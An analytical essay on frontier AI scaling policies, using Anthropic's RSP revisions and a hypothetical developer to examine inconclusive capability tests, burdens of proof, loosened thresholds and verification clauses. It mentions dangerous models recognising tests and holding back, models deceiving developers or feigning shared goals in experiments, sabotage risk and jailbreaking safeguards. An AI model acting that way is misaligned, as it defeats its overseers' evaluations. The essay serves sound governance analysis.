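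Out of 1,000 such models, 200 would be over the line, and the test would clear 60 of them. It would also clear 720 of the 800 models below the line. A cleared model therefore has a 60 in 780 chance of being over the line, or about 8%. A flagged model has a 140 in 220 chance, or about 64%. Either result is useful to Larkfield, because the chance before the test was 20%.

A few generations later, the test has saturated. It flags every model over the line and 90% of those below it. Of the 1,000 models, 920 now get a flag, and 200 of those (about 22%) are over the line. Larkfield's estimate before the test was 20%, so a flag barely changes it. A clear result would show conclusively that a model is below the line, but only 80 of the 1,000 models would get one.

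| The test | Prior | Chance of being over the line if cleared | If flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works as designed | 20% | 8% | 64% |
| Is saturated, and flags nearly everything | 20% | 0%, but few models are cleared | 22% |
| Is recognised by every dangerous model, which then holds back | 20% | 22% | 0% |
| Works as designed, on a more capable generation | 50% | 25% | 88% |

In the third row, a clean result is as uninformative as a flag from the saturated test. The last row shows that verification can fall behind even if the test gets no worse. If models have improved so much that Larkfield would put the chance at 50% before testing, a clean result lowers it only to 25%, compared with 8% previously.

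More tests help only if they fail for different reasons. A second test of the original quality, independent of the first, would cut the 8% to under 3%. But a model that got through the first test by recognising it would probably get through the second the same way, so the figure would stay near 8%.

At 22%, Larkfield can neither honestly tell the public that the risk is low nor persuade a sceptic that it is high. Karnofsky calls this the grey zone in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks he was wrong in 2023 to imagine a single "risk line" that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough to convince governments to act. He now expects companies to spend a long time unable to show that risks are low before they can make a broadly compelling case that risks are high.

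Better access to evidence doesn't always end the uncertainty. METR used extensive non-public data in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but found that much of the evidence it could not publish had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain.

### What Anthropic did when it could not rule a danger out

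In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it could not clearly place below a capability threshold. The threshold covered models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic explained at the release that its policy required stronger safeguards if a model reached a threshold, or if the company had "not yet determined" that the model was sufficiently far below it.

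The previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the threshold for ASL-3 safeguards, but it had improved on some of the biology tests. At that point, Anthropic decided to prepare those safeguards for its next leading model whether or not that model needed them. Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7, including on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside red teams reported that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 needed the ASL-3 safeguards, so it released the model with them and kept testing.

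The main new protection was a set of classifiers, separate AI models that read users' questions and Claude's answers and block dangerous exchanges as they happen. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic designed them to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get past a model's protections on question after question, because making a weapon takes many answers. It protected the weights by limiting how fast data could leave its systems and requiring two people to authorise access. It reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold.

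Nine months later, the question was still open. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite significant effort, including a well-resourced randomised trial. The company kept the safeguards anyway and promised in version 3.0 of its policy to maintain or improve them. Bengio and colleagues report similar decisions at several companies, which added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

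The next case was harder, because Anthropic had no equivalent of the classifiers ready. By the time it released Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, it was struggling to rule out that they had crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Its policy at the time required an affirmative case for any model that crossed the threshold, identifying the most immediate risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had reduced them. Because the threshold was hard to rule out, Anthropic committed at the launch of Opus 4.5 to publish a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. In February 2026 it determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but admitted that this took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In effect, it did much of what the policy required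 for a model over the threshold, without finding that any model had crossed it.

This was a sensible way to handle a doubtful case. It had few drawbacks and gave outsiders an argument to examine. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of the Opus 4.6 report, and Anthropic prepared a revised one. But a report does not restrict what a model can do, so if Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, the report would mainly have documented the mistake.

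### What a safety case can put in a test's place

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report: Claude Opus 4.6* is a safety case built on three claims. The first is that experience with earlier models and the incentives in training make a dangerously misaligned model unlikely to begin with. The second is that Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 found no coherent dangerous goals. The third is that the model could not have undermined that assessment, partly because it was unreliable at complex tasks.

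The second claim depends on the third, since a clean assessment is weak evidence if the model could have fooled the assessors. The third relies partly on the model's limited abilities, and each new generation is more capable. Anthropic expected this, and version 3.0 of its policy recommends that the first safety cases against sabotage rely heavily on what models cannot do, and that later ones add restrictions on the model's access, monitoring of its work, and evidence that it is not inclined to deceive.

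The August 2026 risk report used a longer argument. It divided the danger into misalignment that Anthropic knows about, unknown misalignment that would show up in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would show up only in particular ones. The risk from each is the probability that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. This breakdown is useful because a reader can see which number an objection would change. But nobody can measure most of the numbers, and they are not independent. Anthropic conceded that many of its other claims would fail if its models were better at covert action than it believed.

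Although the argument supported a rating of very low risk, Anthropic rated the risk as low, one step higher, because it was less certain than before that the argument was right. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as a reason for the change. Anthropic planned to keep Model 2 for internal use but was not slowing development broadly. Raising a risk rating to allow for errors in one's own reasoning is good practice, and more developers should do it, but in this case the new rating did not by itself stop anything.

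A safety case can therefore make the grey zone more transparent, but somebody still has to decide whether the argument is good enough. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to judge from in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the February report's argument about AI research relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and Anthropic's own monitoring for signs of acceleration.

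### How the burden of proof moved

During 2026 Anthropic had to make close calls about several of its leading models. It now divides its threshold for chemical and biological weapons into CB-1, for help with known weapons, and CB-2, for help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic placed the model below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It added that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These statements are compatible because CB-2 requires more than significant help, and Anthropic had narrowed that threshold's definition in May.

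Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reached the same conclusion in September. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5, the general-use version of Mythos 5, so a mistake about CB-2 would have mattered less.

The judgements about AI research had no such margin for error. *Autonomy Threat Models*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, records that Anthropic judged the threshold not met in April but was less confident than it had been about any earlier model. In the September card, Anthropic placed Opus 5.5 below the threshold mainly because the model was far from able to replace the company's researchers and internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development.

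The first ground is evidence of safety, but the second is only a lack of evidence of danger. In May 2025, Anthropic's failure to rule out the danger was enough to bring in stronger safeguards, but by September 2026 its failure to detect the danger helped keep a model below the threshold. This change follows from the policy's wording. Version 3.0 applies the AI research threshold when Anthropic determines that a model has the ability, whereas the earlier rule also covered models whose status the company had not yet determined. Version 3.0 still includes a call for a "strong argument" that a model is safe, but mainly in its industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone. For its own decisions, Anthropic promised to explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

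In November, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the AI research threshold either. Mowshowitz objected strongly, citing METR's estimate of the speed-up. Since that estimate was close to twofold and very uncertain, whether the model met the threshold depends almost entirely on who bears the burden of proof. Under the 2025 rule, Anthropic would have had to treat the threshold as crossed.

### Choosing a default

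A rule that stops work unless the developer shows the model to be safe puts the burden of uncertainty on the developer, which is best able to reduce it. Larkfield decides how much to spend on tests and how early to start building them. Weak tests would delay its work under this rule, but Larkfield would benefit from them if work could continue after an inconclusive result. The stricter rule also suits dangers that nobody could reverse once they appeared.

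However, it would cause many needless halts. If Larkfield stopped at every flag from its saturated test, it would stop 92% of its models, and 78% of those would be below the line.

Karnofsky's main objection is that a company that paused alone in the grey zone would mostly seem to be raising a false alarm. He thinks it would look deluded, and that its competitors would be galvanised and would probably find it easier to raise money and recruit. He adds that the leading company can most credibly propose that everyone slow down, so a company that drops back also loses influence over whether they do. He also felt that the prospect of a mandatory halt put enormous pressure on Anthropic's assessors to find that models lacked the relevant abilities.

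This argument is convincing when a company presents a halt as an alarm. It is weaker when the company has said in advance that a halt is the routine result of an inconclusive test, because a developer that says "we cannot tell yet" has not raised a false alarm if the model later proves harmless. But the halt would have to be fairly short to seem routine. Karnofsky saw no plausible way for Anthropic to protect its models against state-backed attackers in time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down just as much. A pause that long would not look like an ordinary delay, even if the company had described it as one in advance.

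He accepts that it could be right for a company to pause on its own in some future circumstances, and he has a private document about what those might be. He doubts that anyone can define them well enough now to base a commitment on them. He may be right, but outsiders can't hold a company to a private document.

The opposite default, continuing unless someone shows that the model is dangerous, avoids the needless halts. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma for policymakers that partly supports it. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. But conclusive data may never arrive. Nobody can ethically run the real experiment, Anthropic's randomised trial had not settled the matter, and people soon learn to ignore a test that flags nearly everything. A developer with poor tests could then continue indefinitely. A drafter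 who chooses this default should at least name the result that would count as proof of danger and check that the available tests could produce it.

Most developers in the grey zone have instead added safeguards and continued. This is often the best choice for misuse risks, because developers can be cautious and still release the model. Anthropic could admit that it was unsure about Opus 4 partly because doing so did not prevent the release. Karnofsky believes the policy made Anthropic's models more resistant to jailbreaks than they would otherwise have been, though he is uncertain whether the effort was worth it. He attributes the improvement to a target that was ambitious but achievable. The next level of safeguards seemed "daunting and abstract", and the urgency disappeared.

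But safeguards must be verified too, and that verification can fall behind in the same ways. Suppose Larkfield's safeguards would contain nine in ten of the models that are over the line. Its 22% chance of running a dangerous model then becomes about a 2% chance of running one without effective protection. If the safeguards would contain only half of those models, the chance is 11%, which is worse than the 8% that the original test left with no new safeguards.

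There is some reason to worry about the lower figure. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay estimated that jailbreaking almost any model would take about ten hours, a minor inconvenience for anyone serious about building a biological weapon. The commenter admitted to spending only about five hours on the question, so this is weak evidence. The safeguards' coverage is better documented, and it matters because even an excellent classifier does nothing for traffic that never passes through it. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes an eleven-month gap in coverage, which the company disclosed in its August risk report.

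Safeguards also inconvenience people who have done nothing wrong, which creates steady pressure to relax them. In August, Anthropic changed Fable 5's safeguards to block about 85% fewer biology requests and so reduce false positives, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Fable 5 continued to block dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. The change may well have been right, since blocking ordinary biologists does no good. But the safeguards in place in August may differ from those that justified a release in May, so a limit that relies on safeguards has to include ongoing checks of them.

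Adding safeguards is much less reassuring for automated AI research than for weapons, where a filter can block dangerous questions and leave the rest of the model useful. Monitoring and better security reduce the chance of sabotage or theft, but they don't slow the research, and its speed is part of the danger. The most direct way to slow the research is to use the model less. A drafter who wants to limit this danger probably has to accept some form of stopping unless the developer shows the model is safe, even if the first step is only to restrict internal deployment while testers work.

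Larkfield's clause on biological weapons already combines two of the defaults: work stops without an accepted safety case, but clause 6(b) lets it resume behind tested safeguards. What the clause lacks is an end date. Larkfield could restart under 6(b) and remain in the grey zone for good, so it needs one more provision:

> 7. A confirmation under clause 6(b) lasts six months. To renew it, the reviewer must repeat the attack and the audit, covering staff and contractors as well as customers, and state publicly whether the evidence shows that the model has the dangerous ability, shows that it lacks it, or leaves the question open. If the question is still open at the second renewal, Larkfield may keep using the model but may not train a more capable one until the reviewer accepts a test that can settle it.

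The public statement prevents Larkfield from treating "we could not tell" as "we found no danger". Repeating the attack would reveal weakened safeguards, and the wider audit would catch traffic that bypassed them. The last sentence of the clause gives Larkfield a year to build a better test and a reason to start early. The year is a guess, like the other numbers in the clause. If nobody can build such a test in time, the halt could be long, and Larkfield's executives will have a strong reason to rewrite the clause.

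## Catching a limit as it is loosened

Larkfield's executives could escape a long halt by amending the clause, changing the tests in its annexes, or convincing themselves and the reviewer that the model had never exceeded the limit. Outsiders can spot an amended clause fairly easily and a changed test with some effort, but they may never learn that the executives and the reviewer judged the model too leniently.

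### Changed texts, changed tests and bent judgements

Anyone who has two versions of a policy can compare them, and Anthropic makes this easier by keeping old versions of its policy online and logging the changes. But the company writes the log itself, and its labels can mislead. In the entry for version 2.0, Anthropic said it had "clarified" two security standards. The same paragraph mentions that it had removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which an attacker trains a new model on an existing model's answers. Removing a commitment is more than a clarification, even if Anthropic was right that models at that level were not yet dangerous enough to need the protection.

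Some changes are missing from one log or both. The log inside the policy records that version 2.1 dropped a duty to define the tests for the next safety level by the time Anthropic had models at the current one. Anthropic's public updates page leaves this out and describes the version as "minor updates". Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, found that version 2.0 had broadened the escape clause, which version 1.0 reserved for an "extreme emergency". Neither log lists that change. As of May 2026, the updates page offered marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, which made most of the important changes. A marked-up copy of 3.0 would be hard to read because it was a complete rewrite, but that does not excuse the missing comparison for 2.1.

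A company can also change the tests without changing the policy's text. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the autonomy tasks named in RSP 1.0 without amending the policy. It disclosed this later that year and said the new tasks better measured the stated benchmark, work that takes an expert two to eight hours. It also admitted that the policy could be read as requiring an amendment. Version 2.0 no longer specifies tests in advance, so Anthropic can now change them without an amendment, which makes such changes much harder to see.

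The best protection is to run the old and new tests on the same model and publish both results. If Larkfield had reported that its model scored 71% on the original questions and 58% on the reduced set, and had listed the questions it dropped, readers could have judged whether the correction was fair.

Bent judgements are the hardest to catch because each one may be defensible, so an outsider has to look at several together. Suppose a company makes four close calls, each with a 25% chance of being wrong, and each time decides that its model is below the threshold. If the errors are independent, there is a 68% chance that at least one model was above it. If all four decisions rest on the same doubtful assumption, the chance stays at 25%, but an error in that assumption would make all four wrong. In 2026 Anthropic placed Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 below thresholds, while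 saying that the thresholds were hard to rule out or that the calls were close. This doesn't show that any of those decisions was wrong, but a reviewer should look at them together.

### Five questions about any amendment

A reader with both texts can check an amendment by asking:

1. Could any model that had to stop under the old text continue under the new one? If so, the amendment loosens the limit, whatever the company calls it.
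2. How close was the nearest model to the trigger that the amendment affects? An edit made two years early is less suspicious than the same edit made a week before a decision.
3. What reason did the company give, and would that reason have been just as good when the trigger was far away? A company may have to change a rule because it costs too much, but it should then say so.
4. Who approved the change, and did it need the consent of anyone who would lose nothing from a halt?
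5. Did the company publish the change before it took effect, with enough time for people to object?

None of these answers is damning by itself, since a company that finds a flaw in a test shortly before a launch still has to fix it. A change is worrying when it loosens a rule that is close to being triggered, is made for a reason that nobody outside the company can check, and is announced on the day it takes effect.

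For the RSP, the answers to the last two questions stay much the same throughout. The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but it does not need the Trust's consent. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to publish a new text "prior to or on its effective date", so the public may get no advance notice. The answers to the other three questions vary more.

| Version | Change | Direction | How close the trigger was | Reason given |
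|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | An affirmative case replaces fixed tests | Mixed | Seven months before Anthropic activated ASL-3 | Fixed tests miss new risks and go out of date |
| 2.0 | The autonomy threshold becomes a checkpoint | Loosened | As above | The abilities did not warrant ASL-3 |
| 2.0 | New AI research threshold; new reports on capabilities and safeguards | Tightened | As above | AI research could outpace safety testing |
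| 2.1, March 2025 | No duty to define the next level's tests in advance | Loosened | Less than two months before ASL-3 | Thresholds do not fall neatly into levels |
| 2.1 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Tightened | Not close | To show what would require more than ASL-3 |
| 2.2, May 2025 | More insiders excluded from ASL-3 security | Loosened | The month Anthropic activated ASL-3 | Insiders add little to the relevant dangers |
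| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause commitment and entry-level researcher threshold removed | Loosened | Two weeks after Anthropic said that threshold was getting hard to rule out | A pause by one company might make the world less safe |
| 3.0 | Regular risk reports and public safety goals | Tightened | As above | To make decisions more transparent |
| 3.1, April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded; freedom to pause made explicit | Mostly clarified | The month of a doubtful call on Mythos Preview | Readers found the wording ambiguous |
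| 3.2, April 2026 | The Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Tightened | Not relevant | None in the log |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold narrowed | Loosened | The month before a close call on Mythos 5 | To match the real danger better |
| 3.4, July 2026 | AI research threshold raised; fewer staff guaranteed the full risk reports | Loosened | A week before the cut-off for a very close result | Steady progress is not runaway progress; some details are too sensitive |
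| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose each redaction | Tightened | Not relevant | Its previous report already did so |

The tightening is mostly in what Anthropic has to report and who can review it, and the loosening mostly in what it has to stop or protect. The new thresholds in versions 2.0 and 2.1 are exceptions, but version 3.0 removed the pause that had backed such thresholds.

The timing is also striking, but it may be innocent. People tend to discover that a rule is badly worded when they are about to apply it, and Anthropic's drafters may have been reading each threshold closely for the first time. A company could avoid suspicion by reviewing its thresholds on a fixed schedule, well away from its launches.

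### Three amendments that needed a harder look

In RSP 1.0, a model that succeeded at half of a set of self-replication tasks would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Under version 2.0, reaching a similar level only prompted more testing and faster preparation. Anthropic said the original threshold was a stopgap while it learned more about the danger, and that it had since decided these abilities did not call for ASL-3. This kind of reason might justify loosening a rule, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had published the analysis behind it.

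Anthropic reported four lapses from its first year alongside version 2.0. It deserves credit for disclosing them, since outsiders could not have found most of them. But in three of the four cases, it changed the rule as part of its remedy. After a round of tests ran late, it doubled the interval between tests. After autonomy tasks were replaced, it removed the ambiguity in the rule, and after a buffer was found missing, it dropped the number from the rule. The first lesson it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility. A company that relaxes a rule after breaking it should have to show that the rule was wrong, not just inconvenient.

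The change in version 2.1 looked minor but removed an important deadline. Evan Hubinger had once defended the RSP against a critic who thought its conditions for pausing were unclear, partly by citing Anthropic's commitment that, by the time it reached ASL-3, it would have developed conditions for halting scaling beyond that level. On 31 March 2025, Anthropic removed the requirement to have the next level's tests ready, and in May it activated ASL-3. Anthropic had done part of the work, since it named some of the higher thresholds in the same revision. But the tests would have been due within weeks, and the public summary did not mention that they were no longer required.

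The trouble with version 2.2 was that staff had never agreed on what ASL-3 security should achieve. Karnofsky recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some colleagues thought even technically sophisticated employees with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights. He thinks this was unrealistic in the time available. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders from the standard, whereas the earlier text had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state. Anthropic argued that the weapons danger came from many people using unguarded models, which a jailbreak was more likely to cause than theft. That argument is plausible, but it was just as plausible in October 2024, and Anthropic made it only in the month it had to meet the standard.

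Other developers have made similar changes. OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, tracked four risks, including persuasion, and barred the release of any model still rated "high" for any of them after safeguards. OpenAI rated several later models "medium" for persuasion, one level below "high". When it revised the framework in April 2025, it stopped tracking persuasion there and said it would handle the problem through its usage rules and other policies. One can reasonably argue that persuasion does not belong in the same framework as biological weapons, but the revision removed a limit that OpenAI's models were close to reaching. It therefore deserved close scrutiny under the first two questions on the checklist.

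### The removal of the pause commitment

Before February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that language. Existing safeguards stayed in place, as Williams and Freund emphasise, but Anthropic changed the starting point for future ones. It had promised a high level of protection that it might lower if competitors did not match it, and now promises a lower level that it will raise if they do, or if it has a clear lead.

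In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons: its thresholds had proved ambiguous, governments had moved slowly, and one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. It had considered defining those safeguards so that they would be easy to meet, but rejected the idea because it would undermine the spirit of the policy. Such a definition would have eroded the limit quietly, because Anthropic could have kept the word "pause" in its policy for years while making sure that it never applied.

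Karnofsky's main complaint about the old policy was its effect on the people assessing the models. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds for weapons or AI research within two years. Declaring that a model had crossed one would have obliged the company to pause or slow down, which he expected to damage the company greatly for little public benefit. He felt pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track to be good enough. But he does not think the company made unreasonable decisions.

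His testimony supports the change he was advocating, so he had some reason to stress the problem. But it is also an awkward admission for an Anthropic employee, and it is what one would expect from the incentives. Later events fit his account too. He predicted that the company would find it easier to be honest about risk once honesty no longer carried such a heavy penalty. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, and in November it declared the AI research threshold met. Critics can reply that Anthropic could easily admit to crossing the threshold because crossing it no longer stopped anything.

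Besides removing the penalty, a company can relieve the pressure by giving the decision to somebody who does not suffer from a halt, as Larkfield did with its outside reviewer. Karnofsky supports outside review but considers it experimental and high-stakes. Anthropic had almost no experience with it, and a company would struggle to rebut an unreasonable reviewer in public without revealing sensitive details.

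He also argued that unreachable goals had distorted the work. The effort to meet ASL-3 security concentrated on a few measures against weight theft, and he worries that it drew attention from the many small, unglamorous improvements that would have made the company more secure overall. For the next level, he saw a choice between taking desperate gambles and working incrementally while hoping the requirement would not apply soon. He wrote that people who find a requirement unreasonable may comply with its wording but ignore its purpose. He compared the new approach to running faster by aiming for a personal best instead of a world record.

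This is a good argument for setting achievable goals for staff, but a less persuasive one about when to stop. A commitment to stop exists for cases where nobody has built the protections in time, so it isn't a defect that the protections are sometimes out of reach. The old policy used the same list of safeguards both to motivate engineers and to limit the company. Anthropic could have given the engineers better targets without removing the limit, although Karnofsky thought two sets of goals would have confused them.

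### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepted that openly dropping the commitment was better than silently breaking it later, but still thought that Anthropic had broken promises that other people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong and says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company so that it could not back out later. Hubinger had told the critic who found the conditions for a pause unclear that they were "very clear", and accused him or her of not having read the policy.

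Hubinger says in his defence that he was describing where the lines were, and never claimed that the company could not move them. This is a fair reading of some of his words. But the critic had asked when Anthropic would pause, and a line the company is free to move does not answer that question. One commenter on Karnofsky's essay compared the situation to a website that promises never to share private messages, then uses a clause about future changes to rewrite its privacy policy and shares the messages a week later.

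Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, conceded much of the point. He wrote that the company's early text and many employees' statements had made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. He also thought Habryka had taken Hubinger's remarks out of context. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

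The two sides agree more than their argument suggests. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. Mowshowitz wrote that essentially nobody wanted the company to carry out a senseless pause just because it had promised one. The two sides disagree about what Anthropic owes people who believed the promise. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, argued that the company and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate. Thomas accepted that the policy had played some part in recruitment. He disputed the last charge because he saw the policy as a way to make regulation more likely.

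Karnofsky thinks the backlash itself does harm. He says he would have pushed for a much less ambitious first version had he known people would treat every later loosening as dishonourable. Drafters should take this seriously, since a company that expects punishment for every correction will promise very little. But readers can be more selective than he fears. They objected when Anthropic removed the consequence that made its thresholds matter, but few did when it downgraded its self-replication threshold and gave a technical reason.

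Williams and Freund started with a rather negative view of version 3.0 but came to prefer it to the alternatives. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its pause commitment and pause, falling behind its competitors. It could keep the commitment and use its escape clause when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. Or it could drop the commitment and explain why. They chose the last, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They admit that something was lost, because releasing a model in breach of a pause commitment would have caused a scandal, whereas Anthropic could probably publish a report calling the risk unacceptable and proceed anyway without causing one.

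Williams and Freund are right to prefer honesty, but there were more than three options. Anthropic could have kept a narrower commitment that it was willing to honour, such as a time-limited pause while outsiders examined the evidence. Williams and Freund also suggest less demanding additions, including minimum staffing for safety goals and board approval before releasing models above a certain level.

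The argument revived in November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, when the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement accused the company of racing to build self-improving AI while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center's charges included Anthropic's removal of its unilateral pause commitments in February. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November.

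The statement's claim that Anthropic has "quietly weakened its safety pledges" fits the duty that disappeared in version 2.1 much better than it fits version 3.0. The company announced version 3.0 and defended it at length, and newspapers reported it as a retreat.

Anthropic was already defending its record before the statement appeared. In September, when a departing researcher accused it of gambling with people's lives, it cited its safeguards and its scaling policy. City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push* described that policy as setting out when to slow development. The wording may be the newspaper's, but it shows how a company can keep getting credit for a promise after withdrawing most of it. In October its chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to actions instead, saying that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned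 away companies under Chinese control, as *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports. Such decisions are real evidence that the company will make sacrifices for safety, but they give outsiders no commitment to hold it to next time.

### A visible end to a quiet failure

Version 3.0 passes one important test of visibility, which is that people could tell when the limit was loosened. On 24 February 2026, several journalists reported that Anthropic had abandoned its pause commitment, and they did not have to infer it from a small change in wording.

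But the commitment had been losing force for some time. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025. Thomas says staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 in January 2025, and that drafts close to the final text were widely visible inside the company for at least three months before it appeared. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved it only shortly before publication. So for about a year, during which Anthropic issued versions 2.1 and 2.2, the public was reading a promise that the person leading its revision considered a mistake. He was entitled to argue for a change, and the company had not yet decided to make one. But people deciding whether to work for Anthropic, or how hard to press for regulation, would have wanted to know that the commitment was in doubt.

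The pause commitment therefore failed quietly, and version 3.0 made the failure public. That is much better than Larkfield's second ending, in which nobody ever announces anything, but the commitment still didn't serve its purpose, because it ended without ever stopping any work. Karnofsky's reason for not waiting until the trigger arrived was that he thought a last-minute change would have led other companies to conclude that such commitments vanish once they become inconvenient. An early change avoids that, but it also means that the public never sees a particular model go ahead in spite of the promise.

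Chris Painter of METR feared that without clear tripwires, danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off alarms. Limits can also be loosened this way, through a series of changes that each go unnoticed.

### Judging today's models by yesterday's limit

Comparing each version only with the one before makes gradual loosening hard to see. Suppose Larkfield raises its trigger from 60% to 63%, then to 66%, 69% and 72%. Each three-point increase has a plausible explanation. After the fourth, the model that scored 71% no longer trips the limit. A reader who compares the latest version with the first sees a twelve-point increase.

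One way to detect this kind of drift is a retroactive if-then commitment. A company asks what limit it would have written several years ago, then checks whether its current models would have crossed it. Someone writing a limit in 2020 might have committed to pausing if an AI system deceived its developers or pretended to share their goals. Models have since done both in experiments, at least to some degree. Whether those cases count is debatable, but a cautious writer in 2020 would have wanted developers to stop when a system looked potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty.

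Imagined commitments are easy to bend with hindsight, so an old text is better where one exists. By Karnofsky's account, crossing the threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI research in version 2.2 of the RSP would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down. Anthropic declared its current acceleration threshold met on 10 November 2026, less than nine months after removing that requirement. The two thresholds use different measures, and the old escape clause might have let the company continue, so version 2.2 might not have forced a halt. But if Anthropic had continued, it would have had to explain why in public.

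Old limits can also be wrong, as RSP 1.0's self-replication threshold may have been. So a retroactive test should trigger an explanation and not an automatic stop. Larkfield could add it to a clause on amendments:

> 8. Larkfield will publish any amendment to these clauses or their annexes sixty days before it takes effect. It will mark the changes from both the current text and the first version, and answer the five questions in Annex E. A model whose testing begins during the sixty days falls under the old text. An amendment may not end or shorten a stop already in force unless it corrects a flawed test, the outside reviewer approves the correction, and Larkfield publishes the model's scores on both versions of the test. With each new model, Larkfield will state what the text in force two years earlier would have required.

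The checklist is in Annex E. The sixty-day rule would make it hard to rewrite a threshold just before a decision. If Anthropic had been under this rule when it published version 3.4 on 8 July, the older wording would still have applied to the models in its August report. The exception for flawed tests lets Larkfield correct real mistakes when it most needs to.

Several small changes can add up over two years, and the old text should still make sense after that time. Larkfield's board could still delete clause 8, but it would have to give sixty days' notice of that too.

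## Letting outsiders see whether a limit is holding

Clause 8 lets anyone check how Larkfield changes its rules, but not whether Larkfield is following them. To check compliance, an outsider needs to know whether a model has reached the trigger, whether the halt is in force, and whether Larkfield lifted the halt on its stated terms.

Outsiders need different evidence to check whether a model has reached the trigger for a halt, whether the halt is in force, and whether a restart is justified. Deciding that a model has reached the trigger often takes judgement, so outsiders need the test results and the reasoning behind the decision. Whether a halt is in force is a matter of fact that anyone with full access to the training systems could probably establish in a day, without revealing many secrets. To judge a restart, outsiders need the restart condition as it was written when the halt began,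 and proof that the company met it.

A model's release is easy to observe because anyone can buy access, note the date and test the model. Pretraining is harder to observe because it happens in data centres that few people can enter. Internal deployment is harder still, because staff might use a halted model on the same chips and through the same tools as a permitted one. The public knows that Anthropic uses Model 2 internally only because Anthropic disclosed it. Cotra (2026) mentioned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some of their training, and the evidence for this was the companies' own announcements.

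The table sets the main sources of information against the three questions.

| Source | Who controls it | Trigger reached? | Halt in force? | Lifted on the stated terms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy text, marked-up copies and change log | The company | No | No | Gives the terms only |
| Risk Reports | The company | Yes, in the company's judgement | Only if the company mentions it | Only if the company mentions it |
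| Outside review of a Risk Report | The company, which chooses the reviewer and may redact | Yes, months later | Rarely | Rarely |
| Annual procedural review | The company, which commissions it | Shows whether the tests took place | Afterwards, if the stop is a definite procedure | Afterwards |
| Staff | Each employee, within confidentiality rules | Partly | Yes | Often |
| Embedded evaluators | The company, which grants access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
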